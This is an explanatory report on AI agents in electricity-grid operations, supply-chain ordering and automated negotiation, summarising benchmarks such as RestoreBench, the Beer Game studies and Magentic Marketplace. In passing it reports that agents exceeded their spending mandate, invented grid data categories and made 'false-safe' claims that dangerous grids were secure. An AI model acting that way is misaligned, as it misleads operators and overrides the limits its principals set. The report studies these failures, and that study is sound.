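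GridMind, from Argonne National Laboratory, lets an engineer request studies in ordinary language. One agent finds the cheapest feasible dispatch, another runs contingency analysis, and both use conventional software for the calculations. In *GridMind* (2025), Jin, Kim and Kwon describe it as an early prototype and report tests on standard model grids. Argonne presents it as a co-pilot that supports operators without replacing them.

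Pacific Northwest National Laboratory (PNNL) is testing AI tools with Amazon Web Services in a research control room. According to the science news site AZoM, the scenarios include choosing where to shut off power during wildfires, and a person makes the final decision. Both laboratories' work supports the Genesis Mission, a US government programme to speed up research with AI. *AI Is Usually Cast as a Grid Burden* (Larson, 2026) describes the programme's funding to develop tools that would manage grid operations and support operators in real time. This funding doesn't mean that the tools are running a grid.

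| Task | Time available | What makes the decision | Role of AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outage review | Months to a day | Engineers | Agents advise in California |
| Day-ahead commitment | Hours | Optimisation software and operators | Forecasts on some grids |
| Dispatch | About five minutes | Optimisation software and operators | Forecasts on some grids; advisory agents in tests |
| Frequency control | Seconds | Governors and fixed control programs | No role for agents |
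| Protection | Milliseconds | Relays | No role for agents |

Most agents on the grid only give advice, the lowest degree of autonomy described in the first section, though some research systems act after approval. The failures below can still affect the grid if a person accepts bad advice, and they would matter more if operators delegated the decisions to agents.

### A wrong or outdated model of the grid

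An agent works from a database that lists which lines are in service, how much each can carry and how much power customers are using. Suppose one of the city's two lines is out for repair but the database still shows it as available. The agent schedules 600 MW, as before. No alarm sounds, because the remaining line can carry that much, but a fault on that line would black out the city. Operators in Ohio were similarly unaware of problems on their grid before the 2003 North American blackout, because their alarm software had failed.

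At the conference panel that Khuhro describes, Alex Anderson of PNNL warned that outdated data could lead agents to give invalid answers and potentially cause cascading failures, in which each disconnection overloads the next component. Anderson also said that language models sometimes invent data categories that are not in the grid model.

Agents can put errors into the model too. Haufe describes a pilot at a German distribution company in which an agent reads planning documents, including scanned site plans, and copies details into the planning data, and staff check the results. Unlike Fraunhofer's agent, which is closer to the control room, this one has write permission. If it misread a plan and nobody noticed, every later study would use the wrong value.

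A sample run of GridMind, published by Jin and colleagues, shows how hard it can be to tell a wrong model from a wrong summary. Total demand was 4,242 MW and total generation was 3,868 MW, a gap of almost 9% that can't exist on a working grid. The solver reported success, and the system's own check rated the solution 7.2 out of 10. The agent did point out the gap and suggest possible causes. The summary may simply have left out a generator, since the log counts 53 and the paper lists 54 for the same grid. GridMind took every number from trusted software, but the numbers still disagreed, and an operator in a hurry would have had to work out why.

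Jin and colleagues also asked six models for the five most critical lines in this grid. Five models gave the same list, with a worst overload of 137%. The sixth model's list differed by one line and had a worst overload of 165%. Either the five missed a more dangerous outage or the sixth made an error, and the researchers had no reference answer to determine which. The five models' agreement is weak evidence that they were right, because models with similar training can make the same mistake.

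### Conditions missing from the training data

In February 2021, a winter storm pushed electricity demand in Texas to 69 GW. Kroposki compares this with a typical winter peak of 57 GW and a planning figure of 67 GW for an extreme winter. The cold also disabled power stations and gas supplies at the same time. A model trained on ordinary winters would have had few examples of these failures occurring together.

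Kroposki says operators most need help in emergencies, partly because they can face a thousand alarms an hour. But emergencies are rare, so there is little data for learning how to handle them. The American research institute RAND warns that AI could make erratic decisions in a disaster that its training data represents poorly.

Conventional solvers offer partial protection because the power flow equations are as valid at 69 GW as at 57 GW. An agent that calls a solver should therefore get the line loadings right if its inputs are right. But it still has to judge which inputs to believe and which failures to study next, and the model may lack the experience those judgements require.

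### An objective that leaves something out

An optimiser ignores whatever its objective and constraints leave out, such as the wear on the reactor vessel in the first section. If the commitment problem above had no reserve requirement, the cheapest plan would contain no reserve, because spare capacity costs money. RAND gives a social example, in which software set only to maximise grid performance might divert energy away from older, less efficient homes.

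The definition of success given to an agent can easily omit an important quantity. *RestoreBench* (Mansutti, Pomarico and colleagues, 2026) gave agents simulated grids for which the standard power-flow calculation could not find a solution, and asked them to adjust the equipment until the calculation found one. A successful answer had to keep generators within their limits and every customer connected. The researchers deliberately left voltage limits out of this definition and reported voltages separately. That is reasonable in a benchmark, but a control room that used the same definition could accept a grid with unsafe voltages. Gaps in voltage control contributed to the Iberian blackout of 2025.

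An engineer can read an optimiser's constraints before it runs, but an agent told to "keep costs down tonight" has to choose many of its constraints itself, and may choose different ones next time. Separate software can check the agent's schedule against a fixed set of limits, but this catches only the omissions that engineers have anticipated.

### Many devices that respond alike

A household battery draws about 5 kW when it charges, too little for a grid operator to notice. If 200,000 of them start charging at once, demand rises by 1 GW, about the output of a large power station.

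The immediate effect depends on how much energy the grid's spinning generators store. Engineers express this as the inertia constant *H*, the number of seconds for which the stored energy could supply the generators' full rated output *S*. With *H* = 4 seconds and *S* = 30 GVA (gigavolt-amperes, which can be read here as gigawatts), the store is 120 gigawatt-seconds. When demand exceeds generation by Δ*P*, the generators make up the difference from this store and slow down. The swing equation gives the initial rate:

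d*f*/d*t* = Δ*P* · *f*₀ / (2*HS*) = (1 × 50) / (2 × 4 × 30) ≈ 0.2 Hz per second

The factor of 2 appears because stored energy is proportional to the square of the speed. In the first second, a 1 GW deficit uses about 0.8% of the stored energy, which lowers the frequency by about 0.4%, or 0.2 Hz.

If nothing else responded, the frequency would fall from 50 to 49 Hz in about five seconds. Around 49 Hz, protection equipment on the continental European grid starts to disconnect customers to save the rest of the system. Governors and other reserves would normally slow the fall before then. But operators size those reserves for events such as the loss of their largest power station. The batteries would have used up much of that reserve, so a power station failure a minute later would be far more dangerous.

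Some small generators also have relays that disconnect them when the frequency changes quickly, because a rapid change can mean they have lost their connection to the main grid. Britain used to set many of these relays at 0.125 Hz per second. At that setting, the batteries could cause generators to disconnect, which would deepen the shortage. Britain has since raised the usual setting to 1 Hz per second, which leaves a wide margin in this example. The margin shrinks if the batteries switch from supplying 5 kW each to drawing 5 kW each, because net demand then rises by 2 GW and the frequency changes twice as fast.

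The danger is that many batteries will act together. Suppose 200,000 batteries each draw 5 kW when charging. If each has an independent 50% chance of charging at a given moment, their total demand averages 500 MW, with a standard deviation of 5 kW × √(200,000 × 0.5 × 0.5), or about 1.1 MW. If they all follow the same price forecast, the total can jump between zero and 1,000 MW.

Simple timers can make many appliances switch on at once, but agents could make this more common. *Engineering Trustworthy Agentic AI for Critical Systems* (2026) describes an agent that schedules a household's appliances according to its stated preferences. Thousands of such agents might use the same language model, read the same prices and schedule appliances for the same low-price minute. CSIS cites a US Department of Energy projection that virtual power plants, which coordinate many small devices through software,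 could meet 10–20% of peak demand by 2030.

Shifting demand can also help the grid. RAND modelled a very cold week in Europe and found that software which moved consumption to cheaper hours improved energy reserves and prevented sharp fluctuations. The effect depends largely on how the devices spread out the change. If the 200,000 batteries start at random times over ten minutes, demand rises by less than 2 MW per second, which ordinary frequency control can follow. Batteries that stop charging when they detect a falling frequency would support the grid. A limit on each battery's power would neither slow the rise in demand nor support the grid, because every battery in the example already stays within its limit.

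### A game with too many bold players

A large, sudden change can also start with a company. In the RAND working paper *AI-Enhanced Decision-Making Capabilities in a Noncooperative Social Welfare Optimization Game*, Tapia, Colbert-Kelley and colleagues (2025) modelled a grid where only some companies have AI. Their game, adapted from one by Wang and colleagues, has two kinds of player. Generators choose how much power to produce, and load aggregators, which supply consumers, choose how much demand to take on.

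A generator's payoff is

*u*ᵢ = −(αᵢ*P*ᵢ² + βᵢ*P*ᵢ) − λ |total demand + losses − total generation|

The first part is the generator's cost of producing *P*ᵢ. The second is a penalty for imbalance, with the constant λ large enough that players can't ignore the penalty. An aggregator has the same penalty, but has a benefit from consumption instead of a production cost. Social welfare is total benefits minus total costs and the penalty for imbalance.

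Players change their choices one at a time, in random order. Some randomly lose their communication link and must keep their old choice. The others choose action *a* with probability

Pr(*a*) = exp(*T* · *u*(*a*)) / Σ exp(*T* · *u*(*a*′))

where the sum covers every action open to the player. Better actions are more likely, especially when *T* is large, but poor ones remain possible. For example, if there are two actions and *T* times the difference in their payoffs is 5, the player picks the worse one about 0.7% of the time. That is roughly seven mistakes in 1,000 turns.

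Tapia and colleagues represented AI by letting some players consider every possible action, while players without AI could consider only actions close to their current one. They tried 1, 3, 6, 10 and 12 AI-equipped players of each kind, and ran 50 simulations of 1,000 turns for each arrangement.

With few AI-equipped players, welfare rose towards its maximum and stayed there. With more of them it rose faster, but a growing number of runs then fell to a much worse equilibrium. The difference was large, measured in the model's own units:

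| Situation | Approximate welfare |
|---|---|
| One or three AI-equipped players of each kind | −15,000 to −16,000 |
| Every player limited to nearby actions | −970,000 |
| The worse equilibrium | −4,500,000 |

The worse outcome starts with a rare bad choice. A player without AI can make only a small mistake, which the next player can correct, but a player with the full range of actions can make a large one. The next player may be unable to compensate, because it is the wrong kind of player or because of its own limits, or it may make another mistake. In the researchers' version of the original game, no run that settled at the worse equilibrium left it. Limiting every player to nearby actions prevented the collapse but kept welfare well below the maximum.

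Tapia and colleagues conclude that AI could harm the grid in this way if its possible actions are unconstrained, a significant share of operators use it, and there is some chance of inefficient decisions. They also modelled three other benefits of AI separately, in which AI-equipped players got more turns, were half as likely to lose their communication link, or chose the best action more reliably. None of these benefits caused the collapse. But the players in these tests could consider only nearby actions, so the results don't show that faster decisions would be harmless for players that can consider the full range of actions.

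The model contains no language model or other trained system. "AI" here means a longer list of options, and people with the same list would produce the same result. The finding is therefore better evidence about large, uncoordinated moves than about AI. Tapia and colleagues caution that they tested one algorithm and could not fully reproduce the earlier results they built on. Their model has no overloaded lines or cascading failures, and it reduces the grid's condition to a single number. They suggest that a central authority that could coordinate several players might move a run out of the worse equilibrium. Real grids have such an authority in the system operator, so the result may apply better to many companies adjusting demand on their own than to generators under central dispatch.

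### How often agents make mistakes on grid tasks

Researchers can measure the third condition, some chance of a bad decision. *Power Systems Agent Benchmark* (Trashchenkov, 2026) tested three agents on 41 short engineering problems, such as setting a relay or scheduling a battery. A program recalculated the physics of each answer and checked it against hard constraints. Each agent broke at least one constraint on one or two of the 41 published problems (2–5%) and on at most one of 41 newly generated versions (0–2%). By the rule of thumb from the previous section, an agent with a perfect score on 41 problems could still have a true failure rate of about 7%.

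Cheaper models did worse, with average scores from 0.44 to 0.93 out of 1, depending on the model and the software around it. One answer gave a fault current a thousand times too small, and some schedules charged or discharged batteries beyond their limits. The three main agents all failed one storage-scheduling problem in the same way, so an agent used to check another's work could miss an error that it would make itself.

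In one problem, the checking program marked all three agents wrong even though they had located the fault correctly. Its model of the fault detectors contained an error, which its built-in tests had missed because the reference solution used the same code. A grid operator who relies on software to check an agent could miss errors in the same way if the software and the agent use the same faulty model.

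These problems were small and well defined. In *PowerAgentBench-SS* (Mylonas, Foti and colleagues, 2026), by contrast, the agent had to decide where to search. The model grid had 46 lines and transformers, which gave 1,035 possible pairs of simultaneous failures. Each agent could simulate 80 pairs and had to report the 20 most severe. GPT-5.5, the best language model tested, found 30% of the 20 worst pairs on average. A fixed rule that checked the pairs with the most heavily loaded lines found 52%. GPT-5.5 had a tool that produced the same ranking, so it could have matched this result.

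Mylonas and colleagues use the term "false-safe" for an unsupported claim that a dangerous grid is secure. An agent that misses 70% of the worst cases could easily lead an operator to conclude that the grid is secure, even if every case it reports is correct. The agents could also have changed the generators' output to reduce the danger, but none of the language models tried.

Agents find it harder to repair a grid than to describe its problems. An agent in *LLMs and Agentic AI Systems for Smart Grids* (2026) fully repaired 17 of 39 simulated grids (44%) and reduced total violated limits from 497 to 237. It succeeded in 62% of cases on a grid with 14 buses (the points where lines and equipment connect) but in only 23% on one with 57, and transmission grids can have thousands.

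However, some agents in RestoreBench solved every case on an 89-bus grid, so size alone doesn't explain the difficulty. The table shows the share of 46 cases solved by four of the seven models. A model without tools had to give all its adjustments at once, while one with tools could simulate an adjustment, see the result and choose the next, up to a limit of ten.

| Model | Without tools | One agent with tools | Three cooperating agents |
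|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 82.6% | 100% | 100% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 50.0% | 100% | 100% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 47.8% | 100% | 100% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 30.4% | 63.0% | 15.2% |

The improvement shows how much an agent gains from checking each step against a simulator. Some of the improvement came from the tools, one of which tested up to 12 possible adjustments and ranked them. Comparing the agents with a script that always took the top-ranked adjustment would show how much the language model added, but Mansutti and colleagues compared only language models. They also ran each case only once, so the results don't show how much an agent's performance varies between runs.

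DeepSeek did poorly with three agents mostly because it often failed to issue its final command in the required format, so no adjustment took place. On a live grid, the problem would remain uncorrected while the time to fix it ran out. Speed would also be a constraint. GPT-5.6 Sol, working as a single agent, took a median of 92.5 seconds per case, which might fit between two dispatch calculations but is far too slow for frequency control.

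Simulation also lets an agent make mistakes without affecting the real grid. *Engineering Trustworthy Agentic AI for Critical Systems* describes Grid-Agent, a system that tries each repair in an isolated copy of the grid and undoes it if the check fails. This is a sound way to test a proposed repair, provided the copy matches the real grid. Once an operator has carried out the repair on the real grid, however, reversing the command may not restore power to customers whom protection equipment has already disconnected.

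None of these tests would reveal the battery problem, because they examine the grid after it has settled into a steady state, and the problem occurs in the seconds before that. *PowerAgentBench-Dyn* (2026) proposes tests for studies of such rapid changes and describes the use of agents in these studies as still at an early stage.

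## Why can a supply chain run by agents become unstable?

Companies in a supply chain act in turn, unlike the batteries in the previous section, which strain the grid by all acting in the same minute. Each company responds to orders from the company it supplies, so instability builds up over weeks. It can start with a small change in what customers buy, or even when their purchases stay the same.

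### How a business decides what to order

Suppose a shop sells about 10 cases of beer a week. The time between placing an order and receiving the goods is the lead time. If the shop runs out, it either loses the sale or adds the order to a backlog of orders it has accepted but not yet filled. Storing excess stock costs money, and so do lost or late sales.

*AI Agents for Inventory Control* (Baek, Fu and colleagues, 2026) expresses this trade-off with a standard ratio, *m*/(*m* + *h*), where *m* is the profit on one unit and *h* is the cost of holding it for one period. If a case earns $9 and costs $1 a week to hold, the ratio is 0.9, and the shop should carry enough stock to meet demand roughly 90% of the time.

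Most ordering rules start from the inventory position, which is stock on hand plus orders on the way, minus any backlog. The shop sets a target for this figure and orders the difference. Leaving out the orders on the way is an easy and expensive mistake. Suppose the shop is 20 cases below its target and orders 20, with a lead time of three weeks. If it counts only the stock on its shelves, it finds the same gap in each of the next two weeks and orders 20 more each time, so it ends up with 60 cases to fill a gap of 20. The agent in the first section made the same mistake when it checked a slow reactor too early and moved the setpoint again.

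### The bullwhip effect

Orders in a supply chain usually swing more widely the further they are from the customer, a pattern known as the bullwhip effect. Careless ordering makes it worse, but Chen, Drezner and colleagues (2000) showed in *Quantifying the Bullwhip Effect in a Simple Supply Chain* that a sensible ordering rule followed exactly will also produce it.

In their model, a retailer forecasts demand as the average of the last *p* periods and keeps its inventory position at *L* periods of forecast demand. Simchi-Levi, in the lecture *Analysis of Inventory Models with Limited Demand Information*, defines *L* as the lead time plus one period. Ignoring safety stock (the extra stock that covers unexpected demand), the retailer's order is

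*q*ₜ = (1 + *L*/*p*) *D*ₜ₋₁ − (*L*/*p*) *D*ₜ₋ₚ₋₁

where *D* is customer demand. Take *L* = 2 and *p* = 4, and suppose sales rise by 10 cases for a single week. The retailer orders 15 extra. Ten replace what it sold, and the other five are there because the forecast rose by 2.5 and the target covers two weeks. Four weeks later the busy week drops out of the average, and the retailer orders five fewer than usual.

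If demand varies independently from one period to the next and is equally likely to be above or below its average by a given amount, then

Var(*q*)/Var(*D*) ≥ 1 + 2*L*/*p* + 2*L*²/*p*²

With these numbers the ratio is at least 1 + 1 + 0.5 = 2.5. It can be higher because the retailer also recalculates its safety stock from recent sales, which can add more variation. Averaging 20 weeks instead of four makes orders vary less and reduces the bound to 1.22, but the retailer then takes months to catch up with a real change in demand.

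A wholesaler that sees only the retailer's orders treats them as its demand and applies the same rule, so the ratios multiply from stage to stage. If every stage sees what customers buy, the formula instead uses the sum of the stages' *L* values.

| Stage | Each sees only the orders below it (at least) | All see customer demand |
|---|---|---|
| Retailer | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| Second stage | 6.25 | 5 |
| Third stage | 15.6 | 8.5 |

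The standard deviation of orders at the third stage is about four times that of demand when the stages don't share demand data, and about three times when they do. Sharing the data can't remove the effect, because every stage still has to forecast and wait for deliveries.

### Agents play the Beer Game

The Beer Distribution Game, a teaching exercise long used at MIT, lets players experience this. A retailer, a wholesaler, a distributor and a factory each decide once a week how much to order, and each sees only its own stock, its backlog and the orders that reach it. Holding a case for a week costs $0.50, and a case on backlog costs $1. An order takes one week to reach the supplier, and the goods take two more to arrive. Customer demand changes only once, rising from four cases a week to eight after the fourth week.

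Long, Simchi-Levi and colleagues, in *When Supply Chains Become Autonomous*, put a language model in each of the four positions and reported that the newest models overcame the bullwhip effect. They compared the agents with teams drawn from more than 100 students at Georgia Tech. Over 20 weeks, 11 student teams spent an average of $3,207. GPT-5 mini spent $2,142, a third less, without any special help. In the best configuration, a small Qwen model with a spending limit and access to current customer demand spent $652, 80% less than the students. Older models did badly, with GPT-4o mini spending $7,093 and Llama 3.3 spending $11,743.

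The student average makes the agents look better than they were, because four teams that each spent more than $4,700 raised that average, even after the researchers excluded a team that spent $208,920. The median team spent $1,735, and seven of the 11 teams beat GPT-5 mini's average. The best agent configuration saves 62% compared with the median team, and the best student team came close to matching it, spending $695.50. The comparison also doesn't show how the agents would do against professional buyers, since all the players were students.

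### Instability that the agents create

A second problem, which averages don't show, is that a model's costs can vary even when the conditions are the same. The same researchers repeated a 25-week game 30 times with each model, keeping demand, instructions and the structure of the chain identical. The last column gives the standard deviation of the costs as a share of the average.

| Model | Average cost | Costliest run | Spread between runs |
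|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | $3,927 | $8,644 | 45% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | $4,026 | $8,912 | 52% |
| Qwen-3 4B | $1,585 | $2,847 | 26% |

A company gets only one run, so its costs can be far from the average of 30 runs. With GPT-5 mini, an unlucky company would pay more than twice the average. A low spread doesn't guarantee low costs, however. In the 20-week games, GPT-4o mini's costs varied the least of the models, with a spread of 13%, but they were consistently more than double the students' average.

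The team calls this "agent bullwhip". It occurs when the variance in the same week's order across identical games grows from one stage to the next, or from one week to the next at the same stage. The ordinary bullwhip effect instead concerns how much a company's orders change from week to week within one game.

The researchers held customer purchases at four cases every week. The retailer's orders varied only modestly between runs, but the variation was larger further up the chain and grew over the weeks. Since demand never changed, the agents must have produced all of the variation.

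A small random error is enough to start this. Suppose the retailer's agent happens to set its target ten cases too high one week and returns to normal the next. It orders ten cases too many, then ten too few. The wholesaler can't tell this from a real rise and fall in sales, so it adjusts its forecast and passes on a larger swing. The researchers' mathematical model gives a lower bound on the run-to-run variance at stage *k*, if every agent adds random errors of variance σ² to its target:

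*V*ₖ ≥ 2σ²(1 + Γ + … + Γᵏ⁻¹), with Γ = 1 + 2θλ + 2θ²λ²/(2 − λ)

Here θ is the number of weeks of forecast demand that the target covers, and λ is the weight that the forecast gives to the latest order. With θ = 3 and λ = 0.2, Γ is 2.6. The retailer's variance is 2σ² and the factory's is at least 56σ², 28 times as much, although the factory's agent is no more erratic than the retailer's. Language models don't necessarily follow the ordering rule assumed here, so the formula explains the pattern but doesn't predict its size.

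Smoother forecasts and better coordination of orders mainly reduce the swings that come from customers. They don't remove the agents' own errors, which can become the larger source of variation when the forecast is very smooth.

### Asking a hundred times

To reduce random errors, the team asked the model for 10 answers per order, and then 100, and used the most common one. Runs still differed widely and still included extreme orders. Using the median answer gave similar results.

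The researchers conclude that the models lack a stable ordering policy. The models overreact to backlogs and neglect goods already on the way, so all of a hundred answers can contain the same mistake. Close votes may add to the problem. If a model is almost evenly divided between ordering 8 cases and ordering 20, a few answers decide the order, which changes the starting stock in every later week.

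### Limits, shared data and training

A spending limit worked better. In the 20-week games, giving each agent a fixed budget reduced the total cost by 25% for GPT-5 mini, 39% for GPT-4o mini, 41% for Llama 4 Maverick and 3% for the Qwen model, which had less room to improve. In the 25-week games, the limit cut Qwen-3 4B's average cost by 22% and the cost of its most expensive run by 45%, and it reduced the spread of its costs from 26% to 12%. The limit stops an agent from overreacting to a backlog with an enormous order, so its supplier doesn't receive a false signal about demand.

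The researchers knew in advance that total customer demand would be 184 cases, and they set the 25-week limit at twice that amount. A real company would have to estimate demand, and a limit based on a bad estimate would either block orders the company needs or allow the orders it was meant to prevent.

Sharing data helped when the data were simple. Telling every agent what customers had bought that week reduced costs by 18% for GPT-5 mini, 25% for Llama 4 Maverick, 7% for Qwen and 38% for GPT-4o mini. Adding five weeks of history and an analysis of volatility raised GPT-4o mini's saving to 69%, but the stronger models did worse with these additions than with the current week's purchases alone. Information about stock levels and goods in transit gave little benefit and often increased the bullwhip effect.

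Rewording the instructions was less dependable. Asking for the lowest weighted average of backlog and holding costs, instead of the lowest total cost, cut costs by 44% for GPT-4o mini. The researchers call the effect on stronger models negligible, but in their results costs rose by 22% for GPT-5 mini and fell by 15% for Llama 4 Maverick.

The largest improvement came from reinforcement learning, in which a model plays many simulated games and training makes the orders that led to lower costs more likely. Qwen-3 4B was trained on random demand and then tested on the standard demand pattern. Its average cost fell from $1,585 to $952, its costliest run from $2,847 to $1,353 and its spread from 26% to 13%. No agent ordered 100 cases or more in any week. Adding a budget limit to the trained model improved results only a little more.

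The chain's performance depended heavily on how the agents were trained. In the successful version, all four positions shared one model, which learned from what happened at every stage. When the researchers trained a separate model for each position on that position's own costs, the chain did worse than with no training. They present the successful version as learning from system-wide costs, but the variant behind these figures also scored each agent on its own later costs. The result is therefore stronger evidence for shared learning than for any particular measure of cost. Independent companies would find the successful version hard to copy because they would have to pool data that they normally keep from one another.

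A single company can more simply leave the arithmetic to a conventional formula. Baek and colleagues tested this on 1,320 ordering problems, 600 of them based on real sales data, in which orders could arrive late or never. On a scale where higher is better, a standard formula scored 0.445 and Gemini 3 Flash scored 0.494. When the model received the formula's recommendation and could override it, the score rose to 0.538. The model was good at detecting lost orders and seasonal products. The formula accounted for goods in transit, which the model sometimes missed, and did not treat random variation as a new trend. Each problem involved one company and one product, so the study did not test whether the combination would stabilize a whole supply chain.

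### Are agents steadier than people?

Jiang, Hong and colleagues (2026) appear to reach the opposite conclusion in *Dynamics of Cognitive Heterogeneity*. They ran 32 Beer Games of 20 weeks each for every arrangement of agents, with demand drawn at random from 0 to 8 cases. They compared the variance of the agents' orders with results from human players at two American universities.

| Players | Mean order variance | Median order variance |
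|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 39 | 18.7 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 29 | 12.3 |
| GPT-4.1 | 58 | 23.1 |
| GPT-5 | 31 | 13.9 |
| People, UT Dallas | 8,434 | 20.5 |
| People, UW–Madison | 1,148 | 30.9 |

Measured by the mean, people look hundreds of times more erratic at one university and dozens of times more erratic at the other, mostly because a few people placed very large orders. The medians are close, and GPT-4.1's is higher than the Dallas players'. The two reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-5, were steadier than even the typical human player, but by a much smaller margin.

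The two sets of results are compatible because Jiang and colleagues measured how much orders varied within a game, while agent bullwhip refers to differences between games that should have been the same. In both studies, people also had the worst failures. In the 25-week games at Georgia Tech, one student team spent $14,755, well above the costliest run by any of the three models, even after the researchers had excluded a student team that did worse.

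The agents' steadiness is also limited evidence that they make good decisions. *Predicting Effects, Missing Distributions* (Zhang, Zhang and Zhao, 2025) used language models to repeat nine experiments on business decisions, including one on the bullwhip effect. The models usually reproduced the direction of the human results but often missed how widely people's answers differed. They were not reasoning models, so newer ones may behave differently. Even so, 32 games between copies of one model are likely to resemble one another more than 32 games between different people, whatever the quality of the decisions.

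Steadier agents still produced the bullwhip effect. Order variance rose along the chain in every group that Jiang and colleagues tested, even though demand followed a known and unchanging pattern. A simple formula that tracked recent demand produced no statistically significant bullwhip effect. Like people, the agents gave too little weight to goods already on the way.

Putting one stronger model into a chain of weaker ones could raise the chain's total costs. This happened when the stronger agent ran the wholesaler, distributor or factory, even though it lowered its own costs. It helped somewhat at the retailer, which sees real demand. A company that buys a better ordering agent may therefore save money but raise its trading partners' costs by more than it saves.

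Sharing stock data reduced order variance for all of Jiang and colleagues' agents but often made results worse in the Georgia Tech comparison. This may be because demand followed a stable pattern in Jiang and colleagues' study but suddenly doubled in the Georgia Tech one. A company would need to test its own agents to know whether more data helps them.

### What the game leaves out

Real procurement is more complicated than the Beer Game, which has four companies, one product and fixed delays. Real suppliers discount large orders, which encourages buyers to order rarely and in bulk. During a shortage, suppliers ration what they have, so buyers ask for more than they need. Both practices amplify swings in ordinary supply chains, and the game includes neither. But a real wholesaler that received an order fifty times the usual size would probably call to check before filling it. The game could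 therefore overstate or understate the instability of a real chain, and its costs can't be used to forecast a particular company's costs.

Players in the game can't change suppliers or bargain over terms. The next section covers bargaining. Some newer tests give players some choice of supplier. *AIM-Bench* (2025), for example, includes networks in which a buyer can choose between a normal supplier and a faster one.

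It is also unusual for every company in a chain to use the same model. *EnterpriseBench* (2026) puts a language model in one position and uses fixed equations to place the other orders, which makes the agent's contribution easier to see. But the equations use only demand, stock and backlog, and leave out goods in transit. The agent's neighbours therefore make the mistake described above, and even a perfect agent would have to cope with the swings in their orders.

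The models in these experiments are small or old by the standards of late 2026, and current agents may well place better orders. But the amplification doesn't depend on the model, so any errors that remain will still grow as they move up the chain.

### Autonomous ordering in practice

In June 2026, retailers were only beginning to let AI decide what to order, according to Modern Retail's *AI is now doing parts of merchants' jobs, managing products and vendors* (2026). Commercial tools often do not place the order themselves. In November, the food technology company GrubMarket introduced an agent that reads suppliers' documents and drafts purchase orders for food distributors. Staff can review each draft before creating an order, according to EconoTimes's *GrubMarket Adds AI Agent to Draft Food Distributors' Purchase Orders* (2026).

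The best-documented cases of agents that buy on their own are experiments by Andon Labs, a San Francisco start-up. In late 2025, Andon Labs and Anthropic put an agent in charge of a vending machine in the *Wall Street Journal*'s newsroom. PYMNTS's *Inside a Retail Store Run Entirely by AI* reports that the agent started with $1,000 and could spend no more than $80 on a single order. One bad order could therefore lose at most 8% of the starting balance, but twelve in a row could lose nearly all of it.

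Andon Labs then moved on to whole businesses. Fortune (2026) describes a lead agent that directs other agents responsible for procurement, logistics and customer messages, while people do the physical work. The San Francisco shop, Andon Market, started with $100,000 and had lost $62,000 after four months, according to The Hustle's *What happens when your AI boss is kinda dumb?*. The agent bought 1,000 toilet seat covers as merchandise and often reordered products that weren't selling. Rent of $7,500 a month would explain about $30,000 of the loss, so poor ordering caused at most part of it.

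At Andon Labs' café in Stockholm, an agent running on Google's Gemini ordered 6,000 napkins and 3,000 rubber gloves. PC Gamer reports that it sometimes bought far too much bread and sometimes forgot to order any, which left the café without sandwiches. It also ordered 120 eggs for a kitchen with no stove, according to Andon Labs' own account, which Willison (2026) quotes in *Our AI started a cafe in Stockholm*. By early May, the café had made about $5,700 in sales and had less than $5,000 left of a budget of more than $21,000, according to Daily Sabah's *Meet Mona* (2026) and PC Gamer. These are single businesses run as experiments, so they show the kinds of mistake agents make but not how often a typical company would see them.

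Consumers are also getting spending limits for their agents. In October 2026 Walmart announced accounts for shopping agents. According to *Pirks už jus, bet su jūsų nustatyta riba*, on the Lithuanian news site tv3.lt, customers will be able to approve every purchase or let the agent buy alone up to a limit they choose, such as $50, $100 or $200.

A spending limit catches only expensive mistakes. Thousands of napkins might cost less than a week's coffee beans, and an agent that keeps reordering unsold candles may never place a large order. A limit on stock, based on sales, would catch both mistakes. If a shop sells two candles a week and the rule allows eight weeks of stock, the agent can't order more once 16 are on hand or on the way. Because the rule counts goods in transit, it would also reduce the bullwhip effect by stopping an agent from ordering repeatedly to fill one gap.

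Such a rule needs a sales history, which a new product doesn't have, and it can be wrong when demand really changes. In EnterpriseBench's version of the Beer Game, demand jumps from 100 units a week to 400. A company that capped its orders at twice the old level would fall 200 units further behind every week, and its agent would be right to ask for more. Someone with the authority to raise the limit has to be available before the backlog becomes expensive.

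## What happens when agents negotiate and trade with each other?

The agents in the previous section mostly decided how much to order. An agent that can also choose a supplier and agree on a price can save or lose money in more ways, particularly when the supplier uses an agent too.

### The steps of a delegated transaction

Suppose a caterer tells an agent to buy 40 folding chairs for at most $1,000, delivered by Friday. This instruction is the agent's mandate, which sets what it may agree to on the caterer's behalf. The agent searches for sellers, collects offers, perhaps haggles, and accepts one. It then pays, the seller delivers, and someone counts the chairs. An early mistake, such as picking chairs that are too weak for adults, can go unnoticed through payment, delivery and counting.

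An agent may exceed its mandate. *Instructing LLMs to Negotiate using Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) tested a buyer's agent against a simulated seller who begged for a quick sale. The agent went over its budget in 7.81% of cases before training and 0.20% afterwards. Payment software that rejects any amount above the budget would block the remaining violations, and it would also work with an untrained model.

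A mandate can also omit information the agent needs. In Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026), 69 company employees let Claude agents trade their belongings after an interview of less than ten minutes. One agent bought the employee it represented a snowboard identical to the one he already had, a mistake no spending limit would have caught.

### Choosing a seller

Bansal, Hua and colleagues (2025), in *Magentic Marketplace*, built a simulated market at Microsoft in which customers' agents dealt with agents for restaurants and building contractors. The larger version had 100 customers and 300 businesses. The researchers scored each purchase as

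*U* = *V* × *F* − *P*

where *V* is what the order is worth to the customer, *P* is the price, and *F* is 1 if the order meets every requirement and 0 if it misses any. They set *V* at twice the average price. If a meal costs the average of $20, a suitable one therefore scores 20. The same meal at a restaurant without the parking the customer asked for scores −20.

When the researchers gave the agents the three best matches for each request, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash came close to the best possible total score. Agents that had to search for themselves did worse, and longer lists of results led to worse choices. Going from three results to 100 reduced the total score by 4.3% for GPT-4o, 44% for GPT-5 (with its reasoning set to the minimum) and 65.4% for Claude Sonnet 4. Most models contacted only a few businesses, no matter how many they found.

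Every model also favoured the first offer to arrive, accepting it 60–100% of the time. Even GPT-4.1, the least biased when hiring contractors, chose the first offer in 60% of cases and the third in 13.3%. This doesn't harm the customer if the offers are equal. But if a better one arrives a few seconds later, the agent will probably miss it, so sellers gain more from answering quickly than from cutting prices. The marketplace could remove this advantage by holding all offers until a deadline and releasing them together.

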